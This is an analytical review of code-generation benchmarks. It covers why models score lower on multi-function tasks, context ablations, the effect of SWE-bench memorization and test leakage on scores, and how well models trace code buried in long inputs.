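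Two newer benchmarks also build their problems by tracing tests, but the model must find the relevant code itself. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes a whole feature and gives an agent, a model that can open files and run programs, a description of the feature and the signatures it must provide. It also runs tests for other features and leaves in place any function they use. If a price-list page in the invoice program had its own test and called `apply_discount`, that function would stay, and the agent would have to find it and use it correctly, much as in version B.

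In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a method closer to that of Fu and colleagues. They trace which functions a test file runs, remove the bodies of those functions, and check that at least one test then fails. To make a larger problem, they combine the functions behind two to nine test files and repeat the check for every file. The agent receives a specification and the rest of the repository, but not the scoring tests, so it cannot work backwards from an expected value like 3650. Half of the 600 tasks have 35 or more function bodies removed, and the median solution changes 433 lines in 10 files. An agent that fails such a task may have overlooked a file, misread one, or made a single mistake in hundreds of lines of code.

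## What the lower scores on multi-function problems show

Fu and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on CoreCodeBench, and all of them did much worse when they had to write several connected functions instead of one. On development problems, which describe the missing code in words, the best single-function AC@1 was 68.26%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the best multi-function score was 18.44%, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On test-driven problems, which supply unit tests instead of a description, Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores on both versions, 73.39% for single-function and 20.67% for multi-function.

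These lower scores could mean that models can write functions but lose track of the connections between them. But a problem with four functions also gives a model four chances to make a mistake, so scores would fall even if the functions were unrelated.

### How much of the drop comes from having more functions

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the usual calculation for a task with n steps. If each step fails independently with probability ε, and the final answer is correct only if every step is, the chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Likewise, a model that writes one function correctly with probability p writes n functions correctly with probability pⁿ. A model that gets two functions in three right would solve (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, of four-function problems, even if it made no mistakes in the calls between them.

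Fu and colleagues publish the figures needed for this calculation but do not make it. Each prediction below is the model's single-function development score raised to the power of 3.85, the average number of functions in a multi-function development problem. The last column gives the success rate per function that would produce the observed score.

| Model | Observed, one function | Predicted, 3.85 functions | Observed, multi-function | 95% confidence interval | Implied rate per function |
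|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.24% | 21.7% | 18.44% | 12.5–24.4% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.26% | 23.0% | 16.06% | 9.2–23.0% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.06% | 15.9% | 15.36% | 9.4–21.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.66% | 12.0% | 3.82% | 0.3–7.4% | 42.8% |

For the first three models, the extra chances to make a mistake account for most of the drop. Gemini 3 Pro lost 48.8 points between the two versions, compared with a predicted loss of 45.5. The prediction is inside the confidence interval for Gemini and DeepSeek, at the very top of it for Claude, and inside it for four of the other five models (Kimi K2, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2).

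GPT-5.2 solved about a third as many problems as predicted. Uncertainty about its single-function score does not explain the gap, since even the low end of that score's interval, 52.5%, gives a prediction of 8.4%. ByteDance's Seed 1.6 also fell short, with 0.30% against a prediction of 2.9%. In the 2025 version of the paper, Fu and colleagues tested 16 models, and older models from the same two companies scored below their predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 3.77% against a prediction of 15.8%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored zero against 12.0%.

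One possible cause is formatting, since an answer that mislabels its functions would fail even if the code were correct. Fu and colleagues repair indentation and function headers automatically, but do not report how many answers were badly formatted. Formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test-driven problems use the same labels and GPT-5.2 came closer to its predicted score on them (13.76% against 20.0%).

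The same rule describes longer coding work fairly well. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) follows ten models through 280 chains of 20 coding requests. A constant failure rate per request predicts the share of chains that finish without a failure to within 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Because that rate is estimated from the same runs, the fit shows only that the risk stays about the same from one request to the next. It does not show that the risk is the same as when a request is posed alone, which is the assumption used for functions in the table.

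### Why the prediction is only rough

The calculation simplifies several things, and most of the simplifications make the prediction too low.

The prediction uses the average number of functions, although standard problems can have two to six. A mix of small and large problems gives a higher score than the average size suggests, because the small ones are so much easier. If every problem had three or four functions, the prediction for Gemini 3 Pro would stay at about 22%. If every problem had either two or six, it would be 29%, above the top of the observed interval. Guan's data files record the number of functions in each problem, so anyone with the models' answers could replace the average with exact counts.

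Functions also differ in difficulty. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o solved about 72% of the development problems from LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and 38% of those from Open-Iris, an iris-recognition program. A multi-function problem takes all its functions from one repository, so hard functions tend to appear in the same problems. If Gemini 3 Pro solved 80% of the functions in half of the problems and 54% in the other half, its average would still be 67%, but it would solve 26% of the problems instead of 22%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports strong clustering of this kind. On the first attempt, all ten models failed 44 of its chains and all ten completed another 46. If failures were independent, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group.

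Counting lines instead of functions also raises the predicted score. Fu and colleagues found that single-function scores fall as the missing block gets longer, and that bug-fixing scores drop below 25% once the block exceeds 30 lines. The average multi-function development problem needs 54 lines of code and the average single-function one needs 17, so by length a multi-function problem counts as about 3.2 single-function ones. On that basis, Gemini 3 Pro would solve 28% of the multi-function development problems.

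Some multi-function problems also include empty functions that no single-function problem tests. These may be harder than the other functions because they lack a detailed description, or easier because many are short helpers, so they affect the observed scores by an unknown amount.

The multi-function prompts also leave out the rest of the file. A model that must write all three functions of the invoice program cannot see how `send_invoice` uses the total, which makes `invoice_total` harder to write even on its own. Fu and colleagues tested three rewordings of the prompts on four models, and multi-function AC@1 changed by at most 2.44 points. They did not test whether showing more of the file would help.

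If the right prediction for Gemini 3 Pro is between 22% and 29%, 3 to 10 points of its drop are unexplained, and the repeated risk of local errors accounts for the other 39 to 46.

### More functions, deeper chains and the Difficult set

Fu and colleagues report that average scores fall sharply as the number of functions (ν) rises from two to five, and call this "a clear complexity cliff". The calculation also predicts a steep fall. Averaged over the nine models, pⁿ for development problems is 31% with two functions, 19% with three, 11% with four and 7% with five. The scale of the published chart ends at 25%, so the observed scores start lower than predicted, and there may be some extra difficulty even in problems with two functions.

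They also compared dependency depths, again averaging over models. When the depth d increased from 2 to 3, the share of development problems solved fell from 12.9% to 8.7%, and the share of test-driven problems solved fell from 19.4% to 2.8%. They conclude that deeper chains are harder because the reasoning has a wider scope.

But depth and the number of functions rise together, because a piece of the call tree needs at least one function per level. Going from two functions to three would cut the average prediction from 31% to 19% even if depth had no effect. Fu and colleagues do not publish the average number of functions at each depth, so readers cannot separate the two causes directly.

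The drop in scores on development problems is about what one would expect from adding a little less than one function. The drop on test-driven problems is too large to be explained by the number of functions alone. Even for problems with six functions, the maximum, the calculation predicts an average of 5%, but the models scored 2.8%. This is the best sign in CoreCodeBench that a longer chain adds difficulty beyond that of its individual functions, although it may rest on few problems, since the paper does not include the number of problems at each depth.

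On the Difficult set, which has no upper limit on the number of functions, the nine models' AC Rates ranged from 1.9% to 36.1%, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring highest. To check whether poor descriptions caused the low scores, Fu and colleagues picked out the 48 problems (of 91) whose parts had all passed human inspection. On these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 39.6%, compared with 36.1% on the full set, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%, compared with 25.2%. Poor descriptions therefore probably don't explain the low scores, but mistakes in individual functions still could.

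The Difficult set is also barely harder than the standard one. Gemini 3 Pro's AC Rate was 35.08% on the standard development problems and 42.16% on the test-driven ones, and Claude's was 27.09% and 25.51%, respectively.

### Ten bug-fixing problems that almost no model solved

The multi-function bug-fixing results need separate treatment because they cover only ten problems, each with two faulty functions. None of the nine models solved any of them. Of the 16 models in the 2025 version, only OpenAI's o1-mini scored above zero, at 20%, the equivalent of two problems.

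If a model's errors on the two bugs in a pair were independent, it would probably solve some of the ten pairs. Gemini 3 Pro fixed 62.77% of the single bugs, so it would fix both bugs in about 39% of the pairs, and its chance of failing all ten would be less than 1%. For Claude Opus 4.5, which fixed 51.66%, that chance would be about 4%. Fu and colleagues also saw models fix each bug separately and then fail when the same bugs were combined, and they conclude that the collapse is "compositional, not per-bug".

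The paper supports this with Gemini 3 Pro's 79.22% pass rate on the same bugs in isolation. That figure cannot be the share of bugs fixed, because the ten problems contain about 20 bugs and no whole number of bugs out of 20 gives 79.22%. It may be an AC Rate, which counts tests, so using it as p would be a mistake.

Two bugs can be harder to fix than one, regardless of the number of functions, because their errors can combine. Suppose the order from earlier, which should come to 3650 cents, goes through an invoice program in which `invoice_total` leaves out the delivery charge of 500 and `apply_discount` adds the 10% instead of subtracting it. The program returns 3850, so the test fails with a total 200 too high, an error that neither bug would produce on its own. With only the first bug, the total would be exactly 500 too low, which strongly hints that the delivery charge is missing. To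 repair both, the model has to follow the calculation through the two functions and work out how much of the error each one caused. This is a modest form of comprehension, and the single-bug problems test it less.

Other evidence suggests that models struggle with several bugs at once. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) tested whether models could find the lines that caused errors in data-science programs. Even the best models' accuracy dropped to around 20% when a program contained several bugs. Those models are old, and the task did not include repairing the errors.

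The prompts may also contribute to the zeros, because those for multi-function problems summarise the failed run instead of giving the full error messages. All the models also faced the same ten problems, so if those problems are unusually hard or share a flaw, nine zeros are little more informative than one.

### The case that more than local skill is involved

Fu and colleagues argue that the low scores partly reflect a failure to plan. They observed that models write the functions in the order the prompt lists them, rather than putting each function after those it calls. In the 2025 version, they interpreted this as a lack of "flexible planning and hierarchical reasoning abilities".

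The order in which a model writes its functions is weak evidence about its planning. The evaluation program puts each function back by its label, so the order does not affect whether the code works, and the prompt contains no instruction to change it. A model that reasons before answering could plan in any order and still write its answer in the order of the prompt. In the 2025 version, Fu and colleagues accept that a good programmer might start with either the helper functions or the functions that call them. The one model that often departed from the prompt's order, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved none of the multi-function development problems. A better test would shuffle the functions in the prompt and check whether scores rise when the helpers come first.

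Fu and colleagues also argue from how the models rank. Raising every model's score to the same power does not change their order, so if only local skill mattered, the models should rank the same on multi-function problems as on single-function ones. Across models, the correlation between the two sets of AC Rates was 0.77 for development, 0.73 for bug fixing and 0.57 for test-driven problems, where 1 would be a perfect match.

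These correlations are fairly high, and they may be below 1 only because of noise. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about −0.15 to 0.90. The bug-fixing correlation is based on the ten problems discussed above, on which four of the nine models had the same AC Rate. On development problems, the same three models ranked highest in both versions, and the clearest change was GPT-5.2 falling from fifth to seventh.

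How a problem is posed also changes which functions a model can write. Fu and colleagues compared single-function problems made from the same function, such as one that describes the missing code and one that asks for a repair. Of the functions they solved in at least one form, even the strongest models solved fewer than 70% in both. A model's p therefore depends on the form of the problem as well as the function, which is another reason to treat the predictions as rough.

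Comparisons with other benchmarks suggest that the multi-function test-driven problems measure local skill more than comprehension of a codebase. Fu and colleagues ranked twelve models on CoreCodeBench and on eight other benchmarks. The ranking on these problems correlated at 0.77 with MultiPL-E, which translates short self-contained problems into many programming languages, and at 0.67 with LiveCodeBench, which uses programming-contest problems. It correlated at only 0.24 with SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real repositories. One would expect the opposite pattern if the test-driven problems mainly rewarded understanding of a codebase. The ranking on multi-function development problems had no correlation above 0.37 with any of the eight, and with twelve models, a value that low could easily be chance.

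### The missing control

CoreCodeBench has no problems that ask for the same number of functions but where none of the functions calls another. For the invoice program, a benchmark builder could remove `apply_discount` together with a function that formats postal addresses and another that reads dates. The model would still have to write three functions in one answer, with the same labels and the same kind of prompt, but a mistake in one could not affect the others.

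Scores on problems with unconnected functions would separate two causes of the shortfall. If they were lower than pⁿ, the difference would come from handling several tasks at once. If scores on connected functions were lower still, the further difference would come from the connections. Fu and colleagues could build this control from their existing problems by drawing functions from separate branches of the call tree.

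The most similar experiment with code used much weaker models. In *Compositional Hardness of Code in Large Language Models* (2024), Wolf, Rothberg and colleagues joined unrelated problems in pairs and asked Llama 3 8B for one program that solved both. They took 200 answers to each pair and compared the model's success rate with the product of its success rates on the two problems separately. If a model solves one problem half the time and the other 40% of the time, the product is 20%, or one success in five attempts. For most pairs of HumanEval problems, Llama needed about twice as many attempts as the product implies, and for some pairs ten times as many. For most pairs of harder contest problems, it needed at least five times as many. A larger version, Llama 3 70B, did much better on the same contest pairs, but on sets of four problems it usually needed more than five to ten times as many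 attempts as the product implies.

Wolf and colleagues explain the extra failures as interference. While the model writes one solution, the text of the other problem adds random noise to the scores that it gives each possible next token. Few continuations of a program are correct, so noise usually lowers the chance of a correct one. For sufficiently long solutions, they derive a limit of this form:

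P(both) ≤ P₁ × P₂ × e^(−Δ(L₁ + L₂)/4)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the success rates on the separate problems, L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the solutions in tokens, and Δ is a positive number that depends on the noise. The paper's estimate of Δ implies that the chance of success falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 20 tokens. That is too steep to match the paper's tests, since a pair of solutions totaling 100 tokens would need about 150 times as many attempts, and the largest increase in the tests was around 20 times. The experiments are better evidence than the formula, and they show that a model can fall below pⁿ on unrelated functions.

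Newer models lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put independent questions into one prompt and graded each answer separately. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell 0.9 points when it answered six at a time. It fell about 7 points with ten at a time, in a test limited to questions the model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked alone.

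Li and colleagues could measure how much reasoning open models gave each question. It shrank roughly in proportion to k^(−0.54), where k is the number of questions, so with four questions each received a little under half the reasoning it would get alone. Performance dropped most on the questions that needed the most reasoning and did not drop on sets of easy questions. If the same holds for code, long or intricate functions would be the first to fail in a multi-function problem.

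In the table above, the implied rate per function is below the single-function score by 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 5 lost similar amounts per question when the questions were unrelated, so these three shortfalls could arise without any difficulty in following calls between functions. GPT-5.2's rate is 15 points below its single-function score, which is harder to explain this way, but without the control we can't tell whether the connections between functions caused it.

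## Removing context to see whether the model was using it

Comparing one function with several does not show whether a model used the code around them. The most direct way to find out is a context ablation, an experiment that removes part of the input and measures how far the score falls. The same model attempts the same tasks with the full repository, with part of it, and with none. (CoreCodeBench's information-gain filter did the reverse, since it removed the description and kept the surrounding code.)

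If the score falls a lot without the repository, the model was using something in it. A small fall is harder to interpret. In the invoice program, the score can stay the same for three different reasons. In version A, a model passes with or without the rest of the repository because the task doesn't require it. In version B, a model that ignores `pricing.py` fails both times, and a model that trained on the billing code passes both times.

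How high the two scores are helps to separate these cases. Two low scores suggest that the model ignored the context or could not write the function even with it. Two high scores suggest that the model didn't need the context or already knew it, and a separate test for memorization is needed to tell which.

### Whether the answer calls the code provided

Hai and colleagues (2025) introduced RepoExec, an early benchmark built around such comparisons, in *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*. The prompt contained a full, medium or small version of the repository code that the target function depends on. Models did best with the full version. The small version beat the medium one, which Hai and colleagues attribute to formatting problems with one of their prompts. CodeLlama 34B, a model from 2023, had one of the highest pass rates, so the scores are out of date.

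The benchmark's measure of context use is still worth knowing. The Dependency Invocation Rate (DIR) is the share of the dependencies that the model's answer actually uses:

DIR = dependencies that the answer calls / dependencies provided

Suppose a model receives `apply_discount` and must write `invoice_total`. If it rewrites the discount arithmetic instead of calling the function, its DIR is 0%, even if the total is right. Hai and colleagues found that pretrained models, which had only learned to continue text, produced correct code most often but tended to rewrite code that already existed. Instruction-tuned models, which had further training in following requests, called the existing code more often but sometimes added needless complexity. Further training on examples with dependency calls raised DIR by over 10%.

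DIR measures calls, which are only a rough sign that the model read the code. In version B, an answer that calls `apply_discount` and then adds 5 has a DIR of 100% but produces the wrong bill.

### How much newer models gain

In the more recent benchmark by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's 23-point gain from searching the repository was very uneven across the five languages. The table shows the share of functions that passed every test and the share that built, meaning that the project compiled or loaded with the new function in place.

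| Language | Passed, no search | Passed, with search | Built, no search | Built, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 42.5% | 42.1% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Java | 33.3% | 65.4% | 45.3% | 76.5% |
| Go | 46.6% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 95.5% |
| C++ | 52.4% | 78.5% | 56.0% | 81.7% |
| JavaScript | 55.0% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 91.1% |

In C++, the search helped almost entirely by getting more code to compile. Of the functions that compiled, about 94% passed every test without the search and 96% with it. The retrieved code probably supplied exact names and types, which a compiler checks strictly. Using them correctly does draw on the repository, but it takes less understanding than finding out, for example, that prices are in cents.

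GPT-5.4's gap in the Python result was near zero, although the context was useful to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 9.5 points on the same functions. GPT-5.4 may have guessed or remembered what Claude needed to read, or it may have used the retrieved code poorly. Gains on some functions could also have cancelled losses on others.

A small gap can also mean that the search found the wrong code. GPT-5.4's overall pass rate was 50.3% with a different search method called AlignCoder, only 1.5 points above its score with no search. DeepSeek-V4 Pro fell from 50.7% to 36.7% with the same method, mostly because its JavaScript answers stopped building.

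Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the same 1,891 functions. In one, the model wrote only the function. In the other, it wrote the whole file from an outline and a description of each function, and the researchers then extracted the one function and tested it in the original project. Writing the whole file raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 50.1% to 55.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 40.2% to 51.6%.

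The paper attributes the result to the related implementations in the same file. But the file's main functions had no bodies in the prompt, so much of the extra information must have been descriptions, signatures and code the model had just written itself. The result is still striking, given the evidence that models do worse on each question when they answer several at once. Here the functions were related, and what the model learned from the other functions seems to have outweighed the difficulty of handling several at once.

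Context also adds constraints. When the task was to write a complete project, a skeleton of its files and interfaces helped the coding agents Claude Code and Codex pass every test on five more of the 58 projects. But seven fewer of Claude Code's projects and two fewer of Codex's built successfully, because the new code had to fit a structure the agents had not chosen.

*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of context. The first is the ten functions most similar to the target's description. To build the second, a model chooses a few starting points in the repository, follows function calls for up to ten steps, and keeps the five most relevant functions. The table shows pass@1 for Qwen3-Coder 30B on the Python half of CoderEval and on DevEval.

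| Context in the prompt | CoderEval | DevEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.35% | 12.90% |
| Similar functions | 41.57% | 22.94% |
| Functions found by following calls | 42.87% | 35.71% |
| Both | 49.48% | 46.88% |

Without any repository code, models reached about half of their final score on CoderEval and about a quarter on DevEval, where more of the dependencies lie in other files. On DevEval, retrieving functions by following calls helped much more than retrieving them by similarity, although it supplied half as many functions. This is better evidence that the tasks need context than a dependency label is, and the search did not start from the reference solution, so the prompt did not reveal which functions to call. The DevEval scores are somewhat too low for every method because 209 of the 1,825 reference solutions failed their own tests in the researchers' setup, and they counted those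 tasks as failures.

### When the context contains the answer

A large gap between scores with and without the context can also mislead, because the repository may contain the tests used to grade the answer. If a search adds the test for `invoice_total` to the prompt, the model can work out the delivery charge of 500 from the test without learning that the project's amounts are in cents.

Liu and colleagues found this weakness in the released code of *RepoScope* (2025), a method that predicts which functions the target will call and adds them to the prompt with other related code. The released code left the target's tests in the repository, which they say may have inflated the method's results. A search for the target's callers could easily pick up a test, since tests call it too.

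For their own comparison, Liu and colleagues hid the target function and barred every method from reading tests or non-code files. *RepoScope* still beat the three methods that search by similarity, with all three models and on both benchmarks. With Qwen3-Coder on CoderEval, it scored 42.96%, against 38.17% for the best of the three. So the leak does not explain all of *RepoScope*'s advantage, but how much it explains is unknown because Liu and colleagues did not publish a run with the tests visible. They also had a competing method to promote, though anyone can check the released code.

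Leaked tests make the gap between a model's scores with and without the repository look larger because they raise the score with it, while memory makes the gap look smaller because it raises the score without it.

### Three conditions for questions about code

*Code-QA-Bench* uses ablation to study comprehension without requiring models to write code. Its questions cover ten Python projects from SWE-bench, including the web framework Django. A typical question might ask where a project routes requests. Each model answers with no repository, with the code only, and with the full repository.

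For the code-only condition, a program deletes documentation files, comments and docstrings. In the invoice program, this would delete the rule about whole cents, so a model would have to infer it from the `//` operator. GPT-5.4 grades each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the average is rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| Questions and model | No repository | Code only | Full repository |
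|---|---|---|---|
| **528 answerable from code** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| **100 that depend on documentation** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.682 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.557 | 0.867 | 0.928 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.639 | 0.859 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.840 | 0.893 |

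Access to the code made by far the largest difference, raising scores by an average of 0.36 on the first set and 0.23 on the second. Models therefore do use the repository for these questions. DeepSeek had the least prior knowledge and gained the most, matching Claude in the code-only condition.

Without the repository, every model scored 0.12 to 0.15 higher on the documentation questions than on the code questions. Models may remember a popular project's manual better than how its functions work, which could explain the gap. But the two sets of reference answers came from different procedures, so the documentation questions may simply be easier.

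Memorised documentation also affects the code-only scores. Even after the program deletes Django's manual from the folder, a model that sees a familiar function may recall its description. Restoring the documentation added only 0.07 to the score on questions designed to need it, but the gain could well be larger for a private project whose manual no model has read.

A model with no access to the repository can score 0.5 without knowing half of the answers, because naming specific files and functions earns marks for specificity. On the documentation questions, DeepSeek without the repository scored 2.43 out of 5 for accuracy but 3.54 for specificity. Leaving specificity out of the score, however, hardly changes the gains from reading the code.

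Another reason for caution is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, wrote the reference answers. No person checked the answers, and an automatic check found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of them. The gap between code only and the full repository on the first set is also small partly because an earlier step had removed any claim that the code alone could not support.

### Remembering the repository

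SWE-bench, the source of those ten projects, draws its tasks from 12 popular Python repositories, so a model may have trained on the code, the discussion of a bug and its fix. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked models to name the files to fix without seeing the repository. They argue that standard testing may overstate models' abilities. But a correct file name is only weak evidence of memorization, because bug reports often mention the faulty feature and many projects name their files predictably.

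A model's memory of an actual fix is harder to explain away. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench's human-checked subset, the first of which is faulty tests. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro found much the same kinds of faults.

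The second reason is that models had seen solutions in training. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the fix and the tests for each task and had it question three other models over 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, gave the new pattern for valid usernames and the correct line numbers.

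The two problems make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that was missing from the task description, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. Passing such a task depends more on memory than on comprehension.

This kind of questioning proves that a model holds the information, but not how often the model uses it, and OpenAI gives no figure for the share of tasks affected. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate such a share in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They showed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without the repository, and human experts judged whether its answers contained facts it had not yet seen. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of memory, though this includes tasks where the model only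 named the right files or functions, some of which could be guesses. In more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

### Disguising the repository

To see whether memory affects scores, Chen and colleagues made the repository unfamiliar. They reworded the bug report, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, shuffled the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. A program translated the agent's commands back to the original names. For the shuffled and rewritten code, they confirmed that the bug was still there and that the other tests still passed.

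| Model | Original repository | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, which may be why its scores fell the most. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, but its effect is also the hardest to interpret. Good names help even a reader who has never seen the project, and a class for database queries with "Ledger" in its name could mislead an expert. Some of the drop could therefore come from worse names rather than memorization.

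As a control, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same proportional drop as before would have been only four or five tasks.

The number of steps the model took is more informative. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's steps by 76% on the SWE-bench tasks but by only 8% on the new ones. If the new names were merely confusing, the two increases would probably be similar. The difference suggests that the model had been using its knowledge of the older projects to navigate them.

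The same disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about three other repositories from 70.35 to 65.71, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about half a point.

The models kept from about 75% (Gemini) to 92% (DeepSeek) of their bug-fixing scores, so familiar names account for a modest part of these results. Some of the rest may still come from memory, because a model that recognises a bug from its behaviour can recall the idea of the fix even when every name in the project has changed.

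## Finding code in a long input and knowing what it does

Removing or disguising a repository can show that a model uses it, but not how well the model understands what it reads. A model uses the context whether it copies a function's name and parameters or works out what the function returns. Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested both abilities on the same functions in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Most of their models could copy a function accurately from anywhere in the input but often could not predict its output when the function was near the middle.

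They call the first ability lexical recall, which means finding code in the input and reproducing it word for word. The second, semantic recall, is the ability to say what the code does when it runs. Their example is quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. A model with lexical recall can write out the quicksort function exactly as it appeared, while one with semantic recall can follow the function's steps on an unsorted list and give the result. In the invoice program, lexical recall of `apply_discount` means copying the line that ends in `// 100`, and semantic recall means knowing that 999 cents with 10% off becomes 899.

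Quicksort also shows why semantic recall is hard to measure. A model that recognises a sorting function can give the sorted list without following the code, so it would give the same answer even if the project's version had a bug or sorted from largest to smallest.

### How much a task depends on the exact code

Štorek and colleagues use the term semantic recall sensitivity for the degree to which a task requires the actual code and not such a shortcut. To estimate it, they remove lines from a piece of code and measure how far the score falls. If C is the full code, C′ is a version with lines missing, and R is the score:

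sensitivity of C = average over all C′ of [R(C) − R(C′)] / [R(C) + ε]

Here ε is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means the score collapses when lines are removed, and a value near 0 means it barely changes. The value depends on the model, so Štorek and colleagues combine results from several models.

The body of `invoice_total` has two lines, so it has three shortened versions. Suppose a model sees both files and correctly predicts 3650 for the usual order.

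- Without the first line, `goods` has no value and Python stops with an error. The model can still guess from the names and the import that `goods` is the discounted total, and answer 3650.
- Without the second line, the delivery charge is gone, and the model probably answers 3150.
- Without both lines, the model has no way to learn about the charge and is wrong again.

The relative drops are 0, 1 and 1, so this model's sensitivity is about 0.67. Python itself would fail on all three versions, giving a sensitivity of 1.

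Štorek and colleagues also used Python as their reference, on CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions in which a model predicts either a function's output from its input or an input from its output. When they removed a single line, the share of functions for which Python still returned the original output fell by 76 percentage points. The remaining functions probably still returned it because the missing line did not matter for that input, for example because it was in a branch that never ran. When they removed more than 20% of the lines, almost no functions returned the original output.

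They then removed every possible combination of lines, which produced 71,994 incomplete functions, and tested ten models on them. With half the lines gone, the models lost only 59.74% of their accuracy at predicting outputs and 44.15% at predicting inputs. A model that started at 60% on outputs would still be right about 24% of the time, even though the code can no longer produce the answer.

Štorek and colleagues conclude that the models fill the gaps with patterns from their training. The models may also have seen CRUXEval, which has been public since 2024. But some of the gap-filling could be inference from the remaining lines, like working out what `goods` must be. That is a form of understanding, and CoreCodeBench's information-gain filter tends to discard problems where it helps. The experiment therefore shows that a model can often pass CRUXEval without all of the code, but not how.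 The larger models' scores fell more steeply, which suggests that they relied more on the actual lines.

### A function with nothing to guess from

To remove the shortcuts, Štorek and colleagues built SemTrace, a set of 800 generated functions. Each takes a whole number x, creates a list of zeros, and fills it with 4 to 10 assignments. Every assignment adds an arbitrary number between −100 and 99 to x, and the assignments appear in random order. This function has the same form:

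```python
def f(x):
    arr = [0, 0, 0, 0]
    arr[2] = x + 17
    arr[0] = x - 85
    arr[3] = x - 4
    arr[1] = x + 62
    return arr
```

For x = 60, the function's assignments put 77 in position 2 (the third place, because Python counts from zero), then −25 in position 0, 56 in position 3, and 122 in position 1. The function returns [−25, 122, 77, 56].

No line helps predict another, so with a 1 in 200 chance of guessing each offset, the chance of guessing all four is about 1 in 1.6 billion. This independence also let Štorek and colleagues count how many positions a model got right, which distinguishes a model that missed one line from one that missed them all.

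The arithmetic is easy for most models when the function is the only code in the prompt. The median score of the six larger models was 86.19%, compared with 55.38% for predicting CRUXEval outputs. GPT-4.1 scored 100%, but Codestral 22B scored 23.25% and Gemma 3 27B 12.25%.

### Moving the code through the input

In their main experiment, Štorek and colleagues placed each target function among 20, 40, 60 or 80 distractors, which were unrelated Python functions of about 200 tokens each. This gave inputs of roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They tested the target function at 11 evenly spaced positions and put the question both before and after the code.

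In the lexical test, the model had to reproduce the body of a CRUXEval function. The six larger models did this with over 95% accuracy at every position. Models were much less reliable at predicting what a function does. The table shows the median drop in accuracy from each model's best position, for Python and for a smaller test of four models in two other languages.

| Task | Python | JavaScript | PHP |
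|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the function | 2.39% | Little change | Little change |
| Predict a CRUXEval output | 53.36% | 34.72% | 14.35% |
| Predict a SemTrace output | 92.73% | 80.39% | 76.12% |

These falls are relative, so a weak model's loss can look dramatic. Codestral and Gemma lost all of their SemTrace accuracy, but it was low to begin with. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B is a better example. With 80 distractors, it lost 91.38% of its SemTrace accuracy, or 53 points, so it must have fallen from about 58% in its best position to about 5% in its worst. It scored 85.25% when the same functions were alone in the prompt, so the extra code lowered its accuracy by about 27 points even in the best position. On CRUXEval, Qwen lost only 23.31%, probably because it could guess many of the answers. The PHP figure for SemTrace is less reliable, since several models scored zero there even without distractors.

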